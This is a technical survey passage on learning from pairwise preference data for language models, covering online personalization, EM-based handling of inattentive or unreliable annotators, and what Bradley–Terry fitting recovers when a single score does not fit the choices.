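A chatbot can also learn a user's preferences during a conversation, choosing which answers to compare. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, October 2026) studies a tutor with six teaching styles, such as rigorous proofs or worked examples. Each student asks 24 questions and chooses between two answers to each. The system starts with no data. It uses the choices of students who have finished to learn how preferences vary, takes this as its starting belief about the next student, and updates that belief after every choice.

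Each student's utility is linear in seven features, one for each of the six styles and one for how well the style suits the question. Each style therefore has its own unconstrained score, and the model has no ideal point. Adding caution and its square as features would allow one.

Unlike the information-based search for an ideal point described earlier, this method aims to show good answers, because the student has to read both. Two poor answers may be informative, but showing them increases the loss, which Puech and colleagues calculate by adding up how far both displayed answers fall short of the best one available. On three groups of students not used in development, the method removed 44 to 48 per cent of the avoidable loss from showing random pairs. That is a little over half of what the best fixed linear rule for each student, chosen in hindsight, would achieve.

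A language model played all the students. It agreed with each of two of the authors on about 73 per cent of 204 comparisons, about as often as the two agreed with each other (70 per cent). These figures can't be compared with those for PAL and LoRe, because they measure the quality of the answers shown, not the accuracy of predictions on a fixed set of pairs.

### EM for unreliable labels

Two methods from 2025 use expectation-maximisation on preference labels, but what they treat as hidden is the quality of the labels.

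Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider chatbot users who are occasionally asked to pick the better of two answers. Some read both and some click at random. Each user has a hidden attentiveness η between 0 and 1, and the two answers come from different models, A and B. If attentive users prefer A's answer with probability μ, then user j picks it with probability

1/2 + ηⱼ(μ − 1/2).

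This is the lapse model from earlier, with a lapse rate of 1 − η. The E-step uses each user's choices to compute the probability of each level of attentiveness for that user. The M-step then re-estimates how attentiveness is distributed among users. For example, suppose half the users are fully attentive and pick A's answer with probability μ = 0.7, while the other half pick at random. A user who picks A's answer 15 times out of 20 is attentive with probability 0.92, and a user who picks it 10 times out of 20 is attentive with probability 0.15. If these were the only two users, the M-step would raise the attentive share from 0.50 to 0.54. The developer then trains only on labels from users who seem attentive. Cai and Li report that this improves the resulting models.

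The choices determine only the product of η and μ − 1/2. A fully attentive user (η = 1) with μ = 0.6 behaves exactly like a user with η = 0.2 and μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore assume for their analysis that μ is known and the same for all users, and prove that EM then finds the true distribution given enough users and labels. They suggest estimating μ from a few tens of expert labels. That is a small sample, because with 50 labels and a true μ of 0.6, the standard error is 0.07, which is large relative to the 0.1 by which μ exceeds 1/2.

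Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, make the correctness of each label the hidden variable. They assume that there is a collective preference for every pair and that annotator k reports it correctly with probability ηₖ. Let p be the probability that the current model gives to the preference on the label. The E-step calculates the probability that the label is correct:

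c = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

The M-step trains the model with weight c on the label and weight 1 − c on its reverse. It also sets each annotator's η to the average c of their labels. With η = 0.9, a label has c = 0.99 if the model gives it probability p = 0.9, but c = 0.32 if p = 0.05. In the second case, training pushes the model towards the option the annotator rejected.

The proof that η converges to its true value assumes that the model already gives the right probability p for every pair. In practice, the model learns from the same labels whose reliability η measures. If annotators choose an answer 74 per cent of the time, that could mean η = 0.9 and p = 0.8, or η = 1 and p = 0.74. It could also mean η = 0.1 and p = 0.2, with annotators who usually report the opposite of the truth, like the rater in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument who always seeks the worse answer. The method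 starts η at 0.5 or above, which favours the interpretation that annotators usually report the truth.

Cao, Xu and colleagues added the method to four standard ways of training on preferences, with two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. It improved all 24 benchmark scores, by between 0.5 and 7.0 points. The result is sensitive to the starting value of η. For DPO on the smaller model, starting at 0.9, the value used in the main experiments, raised the Arena-Hard score from 12.4 to 14.7, while starting at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 gave no gain (12.3, 12.4 and 11.8). Their data didn't identify the annotators, so the method treated all the labels as one person's. Only a separate test with artificial errors checked whether it could tell a reliable annotator from an unreliable one. In that test, its estimates were close to the reliability measured against another model's labels.

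### Hidden quality and a hidden ideal

These methods and the ideal-point model can draw opposite conclusions from the same choice. Suppose the population's ideal levels of caution have mean 6 and standard deviation 2, and a rater picks an answer at 2 over one at 6. An ideal-point E-step keeps the label and estimates the rater's expected ideal at about 3. Latent Collective Preference Optimization instead estimates the probability that the label is correct. If the model gives the label a probability of 0.16, the share of the population who would agree with it, then with η = 0.9 the label is correct with probability 0.63. If the rater's ideal is in fact 3, training will keep shifting weight from labels like this one to the reversed labels. The paper treats this as acceptable on the grounds that structured disagreement is equivalent to noise when the aim is a single shared preference.

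Measuring attentiveness has the same problem. Suppose model A writes answers at caution 7 and model B at caution 4, and most users prefer A's. A careful user with an ideal near 5.5 will pick each about equally often, and a careful user with an ideal of 3 will mostly pick B's. Both will look inattentive, so the filter will remove them. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking account of their prompts when win rates differ. A more direct check is to show the same user several pairs at different levels of caution. Someone who clicks at random is equally likely to pick either answer in every pair, while someone with an unusual ideal picks the less cautious answer when the pair's midpoint is above that ideal and the more cautious one when it is below.

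### What Bradley–Terry training recovers when its assumptions fail

Most developers still fit one score, so it matters what that score represents when no single score fits the choices. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the labels and assume nothing about how people choose.

They first identify when one score is enough. Suppose that for each prompt, the winning answer in a label comes from one distribution, p₊, and the losing answer comes independently from another, p₋. The odds that a label on answers a and b favours a are then

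p₊(a)p₋(b) / (p₊(b)p₋(a)),

which is the ratio p₊/p₋ at a divided by the same ratio at b. This is a Bradley–Terry model with score log(p₊/p₋). Conversely, whenever a Bradley–Terry model fits the choices, some pair of distributions like this would produce the same choice probabilities. A developer can guarantee the condition by having one system write good answers and another write bad ones. But the learned score then describes the difference between the two systems, and no rater's standard comes into it.

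When no score fits, training still settles on one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it minimises

Σ n(a, b) × KL(P(a over b), F(sₐ − s_b)),

where n(a, b) is how often the data compare a with b, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and fitted choice probabilities. The fit is closest on the pairs that the developer happened to compare most.

How often each pair is compared can decide which answer ranks first, even when raters' preferences stay the same. In the earlier Borda count example with answers at 10, 1 and 0, comparing every pair equally often put the answer at 1 above the answer at 10, though most choices between those two favoured 10. When the same minimisation is solved with unequal frequencies, the order reverses once 10 and 1 are compared more than about 1.55 times as often as each of the other pairs. If they are compared twice as often, the model predicts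 that the answer at 10 wins 52 per cent of the time.

When a rater has a fixed ideal and logistic comparison noise, a single score per answer fits all their choices, so this distortion doesn't arise. Giving each rater their own ideal, as PAL does, therefore removes the distortion caused by lasting differences between raters. But PAL with a logistic loss fits a Bradley–Terry model to each person's labels, so if that person's ideal changes, the fitted ideal will still depend on which pairs they were shown.
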